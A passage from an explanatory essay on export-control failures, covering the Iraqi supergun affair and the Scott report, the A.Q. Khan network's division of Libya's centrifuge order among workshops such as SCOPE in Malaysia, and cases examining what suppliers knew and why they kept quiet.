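The officers who met him were disappointed with his sketches because they wanted something larger. James said he then found out through banking contacts that Forgemasters was making the bigger gun. The story, which includes a thousand documents secretly photographed overnight, is his own account of his part in events. If it is broadly right, a private businessman connected the two orders after the departments that had received both enquiries failed to do so.

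A minister told the Lords that the government discovered a clear link between the gun and the British contracts in late March 1990 (Hansard, 1992). Bull was murdered in Brussels on 22 March. MI6 then brought in Customs so late that the operation nearly went wrong, according to The Independent's *Going off half-cocked about the supergun*.

### The seizures

On 10 April 1990 customs officers at Teesport, in north-east England, detained eight large steel tubes. The South China Morning Post's *supergun never was* describes the tubes as packed in wooden crates labelled for an Iraqi ministry's petrochemical project. The labels matched the cover story used since the first enquiries.

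For a week after the seizure, British departments disagreed in public about what the tubes were. Customs insisted they were parts of a gun, while officials at the DTI were just as certain they were not, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *London at Odds Over Attempted Iraqi Gun Run*. Experts from the Ministry of Defence then inspected the tubes and the documents that Customs had collected from the firms, and concluded that the tubes belonged to a gun. Ridley told the Commons that the tubes would have gone to Iraq if the experts had decided otherwise. The experts had the tubes, the documents and a general knowledge of Bull's design, which gave them considerably more to work with than two telephone calls.

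Brown said in the Commons on 18 April that 44 tubes had reached Iraq. Another opposition MP, George Galloway, gave the same number, but Ridley did not confirm it. The figure is plausible because, with the eight tubes at Teesport, it makes 52, exactly enough for two barrels of 26 sections each. If it is correct, Iraq already had more than enough tubes for its first full-size barrel. A minister confirmed in 1992 that parts had left Britain up to 5 April 1990, five days before the seizure, but gave no total.

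Iraq still could not complete the weapon. Ridley pointed out that a gun will not work unless all its parts arrive, and after Teesport other governments began stopping them. They caught two overland loads, at the Greek port of Patras and in Turkey, and seized bearings at the makers' works in Spain and Switzerland. Ordering components separately leaves a project vulnerable to this, because once somebody has identified it, investigators can follow it from one supplier to the next, and the loss of a single unusual part may delay everything else.

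Some people who handled the parts knew even less than the firms. Greek authorities charged Paul Ashwell, the British driver of the lorry at Patras, with importing a gun. *US Ambassador (London) telegram to Secretary of State Baker* reported a British minister's view that Ashwell had not knowingly committed any offence. Baghdad still maintained that the tubes were for a petrochemical plant.

### The charges

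Customs brought charges under the export laws against Christopher Cowley, a metallurgist who had worked for SRC, and Mitchell, the managing director of Somers. Customs particularly wanted to make a public example of Somers, even though this was the company that had gone to the government in 1988.

Julian Bevan, a senior barrister who advised the prosecution, spent two months on about 4,000 pages of evidence and thought a jury was unlikely to convict either man. His main reason, The Herald reports, was the approaches made to the Ministry of Defence and the DTI in 1988. The DTI might have no record of those warnings, but a defence lawyer could call Miller as a witness. Miller had promised to appear, if the headline of The Independent's *Miller* is accurate: "You charge them, I will go to court".

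Senior customs officials opposed the advice. They argued that exceptional circumstances justified a trial even with a "less than 50 per cent chance of success" (Connett 1994, *Advice on supergun 'ignored'*). One senior official, Sandy Russell, warned that dropping the case would be a "hammer blow" to the credibility of Customs. The matter went to Sir Patrick Mayhew, the Attorney General and the government's chief legal adviser. *Mayhew to give evidence to Iraq supergun inquiry* (Connett 1993) describes a stormy meeting at the Commons. Mayhew reminded Customs that the prosecutors' code required a realistic prospect of conviction, however strong the public interest.

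Miller later alleged that Mayhew had also tried to talk him out of producing documents in court. The Independent reported that Mayhew remembered the conversation, which took place in a noisy lobby as they queued to vote, but firmly denied trying to dissuade him.

On 15 November 1990 Customs withdrew the charges at Sheffield magistrates' court. It did not expect to make further enquiries, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1990), so no court tested what either man had known about the tubes. The lost warnings had helped the gun parts leave Britain, and they also ended the case against a former employee of the company that designed the gun.

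### Scott's findings and the government's defence

The supergun might never have been fully examined in public if the trial of the directors of Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned toolmaker, had not collapsed in 1992. After the collapse, the government asked Scott to investigate exports to Iraq in general, and the chapter on the supergun became the longest in his report.

Ministers had maintained that they made an honest mistake with the information they had. In the 1992 statement to the Lords, the government admitted that it was wrong not to require licences, but said that before March 1990 it had thought the tubes had no military purpose. Scott's findings do not support this. He found "clear evidence" that some time before October 1989 officials had information raising the suspicion that the Somers tubes were probably for artillery. According to Blackhurst and colleagues, he also found that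 the DTI knew in June 1988 of "possible military implications" in the order.

Scott accepted part of the defence. He found no evidence that officials had at that point imagined anything like the gun Customs eventually uncovered. They suspected an Iraqi long-range artillery project with unusual features. This makes their failure to recognise Project Babylon easier to excuse, but not their failure to pursue the Somers tubes, because even an ordinary gun barrel for Iraq would have needed a licence, which the DTI would have had to refuse.

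Scott was more critical of what Parliament was told. In April 1990 Ridley told MPs that the government had "recently" become aware of the project, although the intelligence services had known of it since at least the previous September. Somebody had changed "last year" to "recently" late in the drafting, and Scott thought the word was deliberately chosen and apt to mislead. Ridley's statement also left out Miller's contacts with the government in 1988. Scott concluded that the affair was partly muddle, but that "it went further than mere muddle".

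In its February 1996 response to the report, the government accepted that departments had distributed intelligence badly in the 1980s, and ministers said they had since changed the procedures. The Cabinet Office's *Improvements in Intelligence Handling* (1996) describes new technology for storing and retrieving reports, and efforts to get them to the right official in time. Robin Cook, for the opposition, complained in Hansard (1996) that the minister's statement had not mentioned the supergun. The government's summary, *The Scott Report*, said that Britain had supplied no lethal weapons to Iraq and that no British arms were found there after the Gulf War. This is hard to reconcile with the British-made barrel sections that UN inspectors had to destroy, unless the government did not count unassembled gun parts as arms.

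The government's other defence was that exporters were responsible for telling it what their goods were for. Tim Sainsbury, the trade minister, told the Commons that the licence application form asked for the end user's business and the precise purpose of the goods (Hansard, 1990). Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said after the seizure that the companies should have reported their suspicions. That would be a fair criticism of a firm that had kept quiet, and there is no sign that Forgemasters told the DTI of any suspicion when it asked about its tubes in July 1988. But Somers had reported its doubts, and a firm that learns it needs no licence does not fill in an application form. Somers also could not see Forgemasters' order book, while the DTI received enquiries from both companies within three months.

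## How did the Khan network divide up Libya's order?

Libya ordered a complete uranium enrichment plant from a single seller, Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. The network divided the work of making the parts among workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and sent most of the goods through Dubai. No government department heard from all the suppliers, as one had in the supergun project when both British firms asked it about their tubes.

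### From buying to selling

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German consortium that was developing gas centrifuges. According to Dietz (2010), in *Illicit Networks*, Khan stole centrifuge designs there and got to know the European firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan's secret purchases over the following years relied on both.

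The same people later began to sell. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, date the first major deal to 1987, when Iran received help with centrifuges. They think the network wanted profit and more business for its foreign partners, and that Khan also resented Western controls on nuclear technology.

By the mid-1990s Pakistan had replaced its first centrifuge model with a better one, and Khan sold off the old machines. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published the account of B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became the network's main organiser. Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 he shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and went to the Dubai apartment where Khan used to stay.

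In October 1990 an intermediary who claimed to represent Khan offered Iraq bomb designs and help with enrichment. Iraqi nuclear officials suspected a sting and advised getting a sample first. They later told inspectors that they never received one.

It is unclear how much of this Pakistan's government approved. Fitzpatrick places Khan's dealings on a range from the purchases for Pakistan, which the state authorised and paid for, to the Libyan sales, which he considers almost entirely private business. Christopher Clary, whose thesis is the subject of FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, traces the selling business to one part of Pakistan's purchasing network. The sellers had therefore spent years learning how to keep suppliers from recognising centrifuge parts.

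### An order for a million parts

Libya approached Khan in 1997 and bought 20 assembled centrifuges of the older model, then 200 more. Salisbury (2018) notes in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks* that Libya ordered the newer model in the late 1990s, 5,000 at first and later 10,000. Each machine has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. The finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten nuclear weapons a year.

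Surplus from Pakistan would hardly have covered an order of this size, and the network decided to have the machines made elsewhere. Fitzpatrick says Khan had to transform his organisation to do this, because the contract covered making the components, assembling them, and installing and running the machines at a site outside Tripoli.

Information found in Libya pointed to about half a dozen main workshops. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the network chose a workshop based on the kind of component and the materials and equipment needed to make it. The workshop usually imported its metal, machines or smaller parts, made the component and sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate. There the network repackaged it for Libya.

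Libya also ordered a factory of its own, code-named Workshop 1001, to replace broken centrifuges and build more. The factory also gave the network a fallback, since Libya might have had to make any component that the foreign workshops could not. Most of the factory's equipment came from or through Spain and Italy. Some of it was not on the nuclear dual-use list but was still good enough to make centrifuge parts, particularly because the network supplied detailed manufacturing instructions.

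The components had to fit together, so someone had to keep the full set of drawings and decide who made what. Albright and Hinderstein call the network's library of designs and manuals the key to its success. The workshops needed only a few pages of it.

### The factory in Shah Alam

The best-documented workshop is Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian firm with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. It made precision parts for cars and other machinery, and its parent company was in petroleum services. The main source on its work for Libya is the police report of February 2004. The report defends SCOPE and Malaysia, arguing at length that the firm broke no law and that others had exaggerated the country's part in the affair. But it lists dates, companies and consignments, some of which other documents confirm.

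In 2001 Tahir was planning to have components made in Turkey, but he offered the work instead to SCOPE in Malaysia, which understood that it would be making oil and gas parts for Dubai. Malaysia had capable factories and little control over exports of such parts. A Carnegie Endowment (2006) review of a book on Khan describes a general shift of manufacturing to "less suspecting and less suspected countries". Salisbury argues that personal connections and a country's level of development often matter as much as weak rules. Tahir had married a Malaysian and had the right to live in the country.

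Tahir also supplied SCOPE's technical expert, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who became its full-time consultant in April 2002. According to Tahir, Tinner's father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner bought machines for the factory through his father and his brother's company, and he recommended the metal. SCOPE got 300 tonnes of it, already partly shaped, from Bikar Metal in Singapore, a subsidiary of a German company. According to the police, nobody at the factory worried about buying the metal because it was on no control list.

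This was not true of all the metal. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), published by Albright's research institute, ISIS, reproduces papers from a set of several hundred. A June 2002 invoice to Tinner at SCOPE includes some metal that was on nuclear dual-use lists and usually needed a licence. ISIS says another Malaysian company nearby worked on this metal. The papers also name Tinner as the customer's contact in November 2001, five months before the date the police give for his appointment.

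Much of the correspondence is ordinary. In early 2002 SCOPE sent Bikar drawings showing that many of the tubes it had received were of poor quality. Bikar then asked one of its own suppliers, a Swiss broker, for a discount. Anyone at Bikar who read these faxes would have learned mainly that a Malaysian engineering firm was particular about the quality of its tubes.

SCOPE turned the metal into 14 types of component, or 12 according to another paragraph of the police report. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the firm made 15 percent of the components meant for Libya, which is consistent with 14 types out of about 100. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million. SCOPE sent the goods to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya. They did find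 an earlier delivery note addressed to one Dubai company for goods that went to a different one on Tinner's instructions.

Tinner took back each drawing when the factory finished the component. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this because customers of a precision workshop often have designs to protect. An engineer might have learned more from seeing all 14 drawings together than from any one of them, but nobody at SCOPE could compare them after Tinner had collected them. He also erased the drawings from the factory's computer, and when he left in October 2003 he took the hard disk and his own personnel file.

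How much SCOPE's managers suspected is still disputed, but they would have learned little from the parts alone. The police showed photographs of the seized components to experts at Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Board and the country's nuclear research institute, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The board wrote that the parts could fit many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could determine their use without "knowing the full or a significant portion" of the assembly.

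The board's view is plausible, even though it had seen only photographs and belonged to a government that wanted to clear a Malaysian firm. SCOPE made none of the rotating parts, which are a centrifuge's most distinctive components. When inspectors saw complete centrifuges in Iran in February 2003, they recognised the Dutch design at once, despite modifications. The Malaysian experts added that they would first have needed to know that a secret network was supplying Libya.

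### What the other workshops could see

Tradefin Engineering in South Africa made the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and removes it. It also tried to make the centrifuges' rotors, the parts that spin, but failed. Police arrested Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, in September 2004, and he admitted to prosecutors that he knew the goods were for an enrichment plant. The job probably explains part of the difference from SCOPE, because Tradefin was building a whole system, which is hard to design without knowing what will flow through it.

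A supplier who knows the purpose of an order can do harder work, but he can also give evidence. Meyer's testimony led investigators to others, including Gerhard Wisser, a German who owned an engineering firm in South Africa. ISIS's *South African Documents* lists Wisser's 2007 plea agreement. SCOPE's staff, by contrast, could describe little more than a careful Swiss consultant and some addresses in Dubai.

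Workshops in Turkey handled a later stage of manufacture, importing smaller parts from Europe and elsewhere and assembling them into motors, power supplies and magnets. For the housing of a centrifuge motor, Bikar in Singapore supplied the metal, a Swiss firm cut it to its final shape, and a Turkish workshop then installed the motor. Libya later gave up a finished housing, and a White House photograph shows President George W. Bush holding it.

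Turkey and South Africa also appealed to the network because they belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Albright and Hinderstein say that companies there could therefore buy from other member countries with almost no checks on the end use. Tahir named two Turkish businessmen who he said had supplied equipment to Libya, one at Khan's request. It is less clear what the workers in their workshops knew.

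The network sometimes used a firm's name without giving it any work. According to court documents cited by Fitzpatrick, two members in South Africa forged orders for German equipment, though this equipment was for Pakistan's enrichment plants rather than for Libya. They took genuine orders placed by an innocent South African company and changed the equipment listed. The goods were shipped to South Africa and then to Dubai. The company could not have become suspicious, because it never saw the forged orders, and a German seller checking the customer would have found an existing business with a real history.

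### A loose network or a star?

The police report calls Khan's organisation "a loose network, without a rigid hierarchy", and rejects the idea that it had a head and a deputy head. Much of the report relies on the account of Tahir, whom others called the deputy, so he had an obvious interest in this description. Fitzpatrick nevertheless came to a similar view. He counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did business with Khan. Some ran smaller hubs of their own, and some started deals without him.

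Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, describes a star-shaped network, in which each member deals with a central hub and has no need to deal with the others, so only the hub can see the whole network. Montgomery applies this mainly to states, with Pakistan as the hub and countries such as Libya, Iran and North Korea as its customers. He recommends putting pressure on the hub because the customers lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from drawings. Dietz applies the same shape to the people and companies involved, with Khan at the centre.

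The star structure describes the workshops well. SCOPE did not need to know that Tradefin existed, and only someone who also had the other drawings could fully understand a component from either company.

It fits the centre of the network less well. Dietz describes an inner circle of about a dozen men, several of whom had known Khan or each other since the 1960s or 1970s. Tahir handled the money and much of the shipping. Urs Tinner had the drawings for SCOPE's components, and the police could name only him and Tahir as knowing how the goods would get from Dubai to Libya. Khan may not have followed every purchase. The network was probably a small group of old acquaintances who each knew much of the plan, along with workshops where people knew very little of it.

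A network that runs through one hub should stop working if the hub is arrested, whereas a loose network might carry on. Fitzpatrick warned in 2007 that removing the leaders would not necessarily end the business. Investigators were confident that none of the roughly 40 people publicly linked to Khan was still involved, though only a few were in prison. They were less sure about unidentified associates. The remaining sellers were mostly individuals offering a few dual-use goods, and none could supply nearly everything needed for an enrichment plant, as Khan's group had. On this point the star seems the better model, because the suppliers left after the hub was gone could not combine their goods as it had.

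### How the network came apart

Intelligence agencies discovered the Libyan order by getting inside the network. The United States had at least partly penetrated it by 2000, according to Albright and Hinderstein. Montgomery (2025) writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that American and British agencies knew by then that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and that they later tracked parts from the factory.

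The agencies' informants probably included the Tinners. Dietz reports that the family is widely believed to have given information to the CIA and MI6, though this has not been officially confirmed. It is unclear when this started. According to some reports, Urs Tinner was working for the CIA by 2000 or 2001, but Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with it to 2003. Tinner has said he falsified some of the components, but ISIS points out that in March 2002 he was still taking care over the quality of the metal, which would be odd if he was sabotaging them.

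In August 2003 workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts onto a ship. A New York Times report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, says the CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory and satellites followed the cargo to Dubai. Somebody there relabelled the cargo "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. American and British agencies, working with the German and Italian authorities, had the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials searched it on 4 October and seized the five containers. The police report lists components totalling more than 25,000 pieces, packed in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them.

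Other parts on the same ship got through. Tahir told the police that the BBC China was also carrying a Turkish consignment for Workshop 1001, and Albright and Hinderstein confirm that the search missed many centrifuge parts made in Turkey. Tahir said he sent Libya more Turkish equipment through Dubai two weeks later, and that arrived too. Officials had followed the Malaysian containers for two months without finding out what else would be on the ship. Splitting the work among workshops still gave the network some protection, even from people who had already infiltrated it.

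The Malaysian police learned of the affair only on 10 November, when CIA and MI6 officers visited them. Libya revealed much more after it gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. Unlike Iran, it provided what Albright and Hinderstein consider a credible account of its purchases, and investigators could now trace the order from the buyer back to the workshops. Libya had received many components for the newer centrifuge but could not have assembled one complete machine from them. No rotor tubes had arrived under the order.

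### The cost of watching

The American and British governments decided to shut the network down only in early 2003, about three years after their agencies had infiltrated it. In the meantime, Libya received two samples of the newer centrifuge in September 2000, documents on how to build a nuclear weapon in late 2001 or early 2002, and the first components from the large order in December 2002. By late 2003 Libya also had an extensive collection of machines for Workshop 1001.

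The weapon documents were probably the most serious loss. They included drawings of nearly the whole bomb, precise enough for Libya to make most of the parts. Libya handed them over to inspectors, reportedly in two shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop, and said it had done nothing with them. But drawings are easy to copy, so a government that lets them be delivered cannot be sure of recovering every copy.

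Earlier action would also have had drawbacks. Stopping one shipment in 2000 might have exposed a single workshop and warned all the others, and it might not have persuaded Pakistan to act against Khan. When the United States had complained about him before, Pakistan's government usually denied everything, and Washington was unwilling or unable to produce enough evidence to change that. Khan was a national hero who ran a vital part of the country's weapons programme. After the BBC China interception and Libya's disclosures, Secretary of State Colin Powell could tell President Pervez Musharraf that the United States knew enough to go public within weeks. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004. He confessed, received a conditional pardon and was put under house arrest.

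The three years of waiting may not have been planned. Albright and Hinderstein blame the failure to stop Khan in the 1990s partly on conflicting priorities in relations with Pakistan and partly on incomplete intelligence, and neither problem disappeared in 2000. Montgomery, by contrast, writes that the agencies let the network run only until it seemed dangerous, and he considers the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for nonproliferation overall. The stolen plans were incomplete and the machine was difficult to build. He cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed a simpler centrifuge themselves. Khan's customers also used the same parts, so governments learned which purchases to watch for.

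Albright and Hinderstein think that Iran probably could not have enriched uranium with centrifuges at all without the network. The disagreement is largely about what Iran would have done otherwise. Khan may have slowed Iran down if it would have built a simpler machine, but he gave it a programme if it would have got nowhere. Neither view settles whether the agencies should have acted sooner against the Libyan order. Libya never ran its plant, so the harm was small. The greater danger lay with customers the agencies were not watching, and Albright and Hinderstein could not rule out that some components made for Libya had gone to someone else.

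Slow starts also made many of the later investigations harder, because they gave members of the network time to destroy records. Swiss prosecutors opened a case against Urs and Marco Tinner in October 2004 and against their father the following year. When the case came to court in 2012, prosecutors asked for 50 months in prison for Urs, 41 for Marco and a suspended sentence for their father. Morocco World News reported that all three would go free under a plea bargain because of the time they had already spent in custody.

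## Did the suppliers really not know?

Firms that supplied secret weapons programmes usually said afterwards that they had not known, and some of them were telling the truth. When Khan's sales were exposed, the Taipei Times (2004) reported that some companies in the network had sold precision parts honestly, without knowing where they would end up, while others had knowingly forwarded secret shipments for him. Many suppliers fall somewhere between these two groups. A supplier may have been deceived, may have suspected something and reported it, may have suspected something and kept quiet, or may have known.

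### From deceived to complicit

It is hard to prove from a supplier's files that it was deceived, because an honest firm and a firm that hides what it knows can leave much the same paperwork. The buyer's efforts to deceive are often better evidence. Urs Tinner took care to leave no drawings at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, which suggests he did not want the staff to work out what they were making, though he may also have been destroying evidence.

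The Malaysian police thought some other suppliers were also unaware, because some of the parts resembled equipment for oil drilling or water treatment. They believed the suppliers who did know were mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, and firms with that history would find it hard to claim they did not recognise the customer.

Somers, the forging company that warned British officials about the supergun tubes in 1988, is the clearest case of a supplier that reported its suspicions. Somers and the inverter maker Emerson both told officials about orders they were still willing to fill.

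Other suppliers had doubts and went ahead quietly, as the director of the Swiss forging firm SMB did with Iraq's "car parts". Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer who worked on Libya's order in South Africa, also kept silent. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) quotes his explanation to the journalist Steve Coll. Geiges was three years from retirement and thought he could either do the job as well as possible or go to the authorities and risk making a fool of himself if the work turned out to be legal. He expected a whistle-blower to lose his job and part of his pension, and to become "a pariah which no other employer would touch".

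Two years into the work, Geiges realised that the customers must be Middle Eastern, but told himself that the plant was too small to matter. He agreed with Coll that a year's output would be enough for one bomb, but said that at this rate it would have taken about two hundred years to catch up with Israel. By this stage he had more than a suspicion. South African prosecutors had charged Geiges before the interview, so he had reason to present himself as an employee with little choice, but his account also reflects badly on him.

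Some suppliers clearly knew what their equipment was for. Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted knowing that his was for an enrichment plant, and the owner of H+H Metalform later said that his firm's machine was for rocket bodies.

### Peter Griffin's defence

Peter Griffin, a British businessman, supplied Pakistan's nuclear programme for many years. He told Coll that British customs investigators once asked why he would do something as immoral as help Pakistan get the bomb. "Well, so what?" he replied, and argued that the world is safer if everybody has "a big stick" than if only a couple of people do. He also thought the nuclear powers wanted to keep the technology to themselves so they could sell energy once the oil ran out.

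Perkovich considers such arguments a cover for greed, but finds it telling that even these suppliers felt the need to justify themselves morally. The arguments also bear on what Griffin knew, because when he defends helping Pakistan on principle, he is not claiming that Pakistan fooled him.

Griffin's part in the Libyan order is less certain. Tahir, the network's organiser, told the Malaysian police that Griffin had drawn up the layout of Workshop 1001, Libya's planned centrifuge factory, and supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace for it. He also said that Griffin had twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to operate the lathe. The police had a note dated March 2001, allegedly signed by Griffin, that recommended machines for the SCOPE factory, and Tinner later installed one of them. The note gives some support to Tahir's account of Griffin's role at SCOPE, but on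 the Libyan workshop the police relied mainly on the word of Tahir, who had good reason to spread the blame.

Whether Griffin's shipments met the export controls then in force is a separate matter. Under list-based controls, a seller could know exactly what an unlisted lathe was for and still not need a licence, so proof that a sale was legal is little evidence of what the seller knew. A seller could also break the law in good faith by misreading a technical definition.

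### SCOPE's managers

The police concluded in February 2004 that SCOPE's managers did not know the parts were for centrifuges and believed the order was legitimate. That month the managers opened the factory to journalists. "To me, they were just normal parts," the factory manager told the Taipei Times. A spokeswoman held up a polished lump of metal the size of a baseball and said it could be an ashtray.

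She also said that the Dubai customer had never told SCOPE what the parts were for, and that SCOPE had never asked. The company made no background checks on its clients and relied on a contract clause that protected it if a customer did anything illegal. Her account does not fit well with the police report, in which Tahir had offered SCOPE work on oil and gas parts. Perhaps he described the business in general terms and nobody asked about the particular parts. The clause suggests that the firm had at least considered that a customer might be breaking the law.

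The police played down the order as a one-off outside SCOPE's core business, but according to the Taipei Times they also said that SCOPE had built the factory to fill it. Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark* describes the company as set up for this venture. About 15 contract workers made the parts and lost their jobs when the order was complete. Because the managers had built a factory for one customer, they had an unusually good reason to find out who he was, but they also stood to lose an unusual amount by asking.

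Tahir had also been a friend of Kamaluddin Abdullah since the mid-1990s. Kamaluddin controlled SCOPE's parent company, Scomi, and Tahir's wife had once owned a stake in it. This could mean that the managers trusted Tahir and asked nothing, or that they knew more about him than they admitted. Kamaluddin's father, Malaysia's prime minister, had ordered the police investigation. The findings may still be right, but it would have been hard for the police to reach different ones.

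American and European officials told reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses other than enrichment. The police report records that Malaysian nuclear experts disagreed. Even if the foreign officials were right, they were describing what a specialist would see, and the spokeswoman said that SCOPE's engineers lacked the expertise to tell. Dawn's *N-trading* reports that Scomi said a statement by the American official John Bolton had cleared it.

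Five years later, in January 2009, the United States took a different view of two of the managers. It sanctioned 13 people and three companies linked to Khan, including Shah Hakim Zain, Scomi's chief executive, and Shamsul Bahrin Rukiban, SCOPE's general manager. SCOPE itself was not on the list. The State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) states that both men had "materially and with requisite knowledge contributed" to a country's efforts to get nuclear material or weapons, and had "knowingly aided or abetted" such efforts.

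These phrases come from the laws under which the department acted, though they sound like findings about what the two men knew. The department applied the same words to Khan himself, and knowledge in export law can mean something less than certainty. The notice contains no facts about what either man did. The State Department's public statement, *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), mentions a multi-year review of the available information and says that the sanctions should prevent further dealings and warn others, but it gives no reasons for sanctioning any particular person.

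The sanctions are a poor guide to who knew most. The department froze the assets of ten people on the list but not those of the two Malaysians, perhaps because it had weaker evidence against them or thought them less dangerous. Tinner is not on the list, although he ran the work at SCOPE. He and his family had reportedly been informants for the CIA.

In a company statement on 16 January, Shah Hakim said that nobody had notified him of the sanctions and that he had not been involved in any further investigation since 2004 (The Nut Graph, 2009). Malaysia's foreign minister said the government would not accept the allegations without proof. The United States lifted the sanctions on Shah Hakim in July 2011, and the State Department's *Lifting of Sanctions on Person Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Procurement* (2011) again gives no reasons. Some of the measures were due to last only two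 years anyway. A request to end sanctions was not proof of innocence, since Tahir made one too (State Department, *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request To Terminate Sanctions*, 2019).

Tahir reportedly said later that Shah Hakim had known where the parts were going, and in 2009 sued him and Kamaluddin for 75 million ringgit. Both claims come from Surf Wiki's *Scomi Precision Engineering nuclear scandal*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, and Tahir had money at stake. But the police had also relied on Tahir when they cleared the company. On the public evidence, SCOPE's managers did not ask what they were making, but it is unclear whether they had a particular reason not to.

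### What an alert seller can notice

In June 2003 a Pakistani businessman, Humayun Khan (no relation to A.Q. Khan), asked Asher Karni in Cape Town to buy him triggered spark gaps. These are fast electrical switches. Hospitals use them in machines that break up kidney stones, and they can also detonate nuclear weapons. An American firm could send them to South Africa without a licence, but not to Pakistan.

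Karni first tried the French sales representative of the American maker, PerkinElmer. The Justice Department's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005) reports that the representative quoted a price but said that the devices needed an American licence. Karni would also have to certify that they would stay in South Africa and would not have a nuclear use. He declined the order because of these conditions. After Khan pressed him to find another source, Karni turned to a broker in New Jersey, who ordered 200. The representative had asked the right questions, but there is no sign that anyone told the authorities about the enquiry, so Karni was free to try another supplier.

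The stated end user was a large public hospital in Soweto. A PerkinElmer spokesman told Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) that customers most commonly ask for five or six of the devices. A urologist at the hospital said it had only one machine that could use them, bought a year after the first shipment. He told PBS's *Underground Market* that the devices "sure as hell are not wanted here". A seller who knew roughly how many kidney-stone machines a hospital has could have spotted this red flag without knowing anything about nuclear weapons.

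Yet an informant exposed Karni, not the size of the order. In July 2003 an anonymous person in South Africa with access to Karni's emails told American agents about the plan. The agents then went to PerkinElmer, which agreed to disable the devices, and in October they followed the first 66 through South Africa and the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. The broker was still placing the order when the agents arrived, so nobody can say whether PerkinElmer would have questioned it unprompted. One export-control researcher estimated a fifty-fifty chance that the deals would never have been discovered without the informant.

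The Justice Department's account confirms the 200 devices, the representative's questions and the informant, but does not mention the hospital. That detail comes from a federal agent's affidavit, which Fox News' *Arrest Ties Pakistan to Nuke Black Market* describes. A Commerce Department list of cases (2006) adds that Khan falsely claimed a medical use.

Karni pleaded guilty to five charges and received three years in prison, well below the guideline range because he had helped the investigators. People who knew him disagreed about what he had known. His wife said he thought he was selling medical equipment, while his former employer's lawyer said that a man with his technical knowledge would have recognised the danger. The conviction does not settle this, because prosecutors had to prove only that he exported the devices without a licence, though it shows that he knew about the controls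 and evaded them.

In a more recent American case, the seller reported the request as suspicious. David Bohmerwald's company in Raleigh, North Carolina, bought 100 accelerometers, sensors that can help missiles fly more accurately, from an American electronics firm. Bohmerwald had said that the devices were for a company in Missouri, but the Justice Department reports that when agents contacted that company, it denied having any order with him. He received the devices anyway and left two parcels at a shipping shop, one of them addressed to a business in China. Public Radio East's *North Carolina company owner pleads guilty over attempted technology sale to China* (2025) reported his guilty plea in March 2025. The firm did not have to know what the Chinese customer wanted to report its suspicion, and agents needed only to contact the named end user to disprove Bohmerwald's story.

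### Why firms keep quiet

The most obvious reason is that a seller who reports a customer may lose the order at once, while the harm a report might prevent is distant and uncertain. Refusing an order can also seem pointless. SCOPE's factory manager said that up to 30 other companies in Malaysia could have made the same parts. If so, a refusal would mainly have sent Tahir to one of them. A report would have been more useful, because it could have alerted the authorities to Tahir wherever he went next.

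Staff who see only drawings may have nothing definite to report. A machinist can say only that the customer is secretive, which is not unusual. Geiges's fear of looking foolish shows how this uncertainty discourages even people who have a fairly good idea of what is going on. He knew how a false alarm would harm him personally, but he could not be sure that there was anything illegal to stop.

It also matters whether there is an obvious place to report a suspicion. Somers warned several parts of government in 1988, but they lost track of the warning. Karni's informant rang a Commerce Department hotline, and the agents there acted on the call. A firm that reports a customer may also draw attention to its own earlier shipments, and its managers cannot be certain officials will treat them as witnesses rather than suspects.

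### Punishing firms that come forward

British customs officers charged the managing director of Somers, then dropped the case largely because of the company's warnings. Careful companies might have concluded from this that they should put every warning in writing, and less careful ones that it was safer not to draw attention to themselves.

The United States now offers lighter penalties to firms that report their own violations. In a case settled in January 2026, the engineering company Exyte told the Commerce Department about violations in China involving goods that were not on any specific control list. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026) explains that the department still charged Exyte but set the penalty below the legal maximum of about $5.7 million. Reporting the violations probably also helped Exyte avoid a ban on exporting.

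Between 2020 and 2024, Bosch subsidiaries sold more than $70 million worth of sensor products and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required authorisation. Traders Union's *Justice Department declines prosecution of Bosch in China export control case* reports that the Justice Department did not prosecute, under its self-disclosure policy. But Bosch still had to give up about $11.4 million in profits, partly offset against a Commerce Department fine of about $36.2 million.

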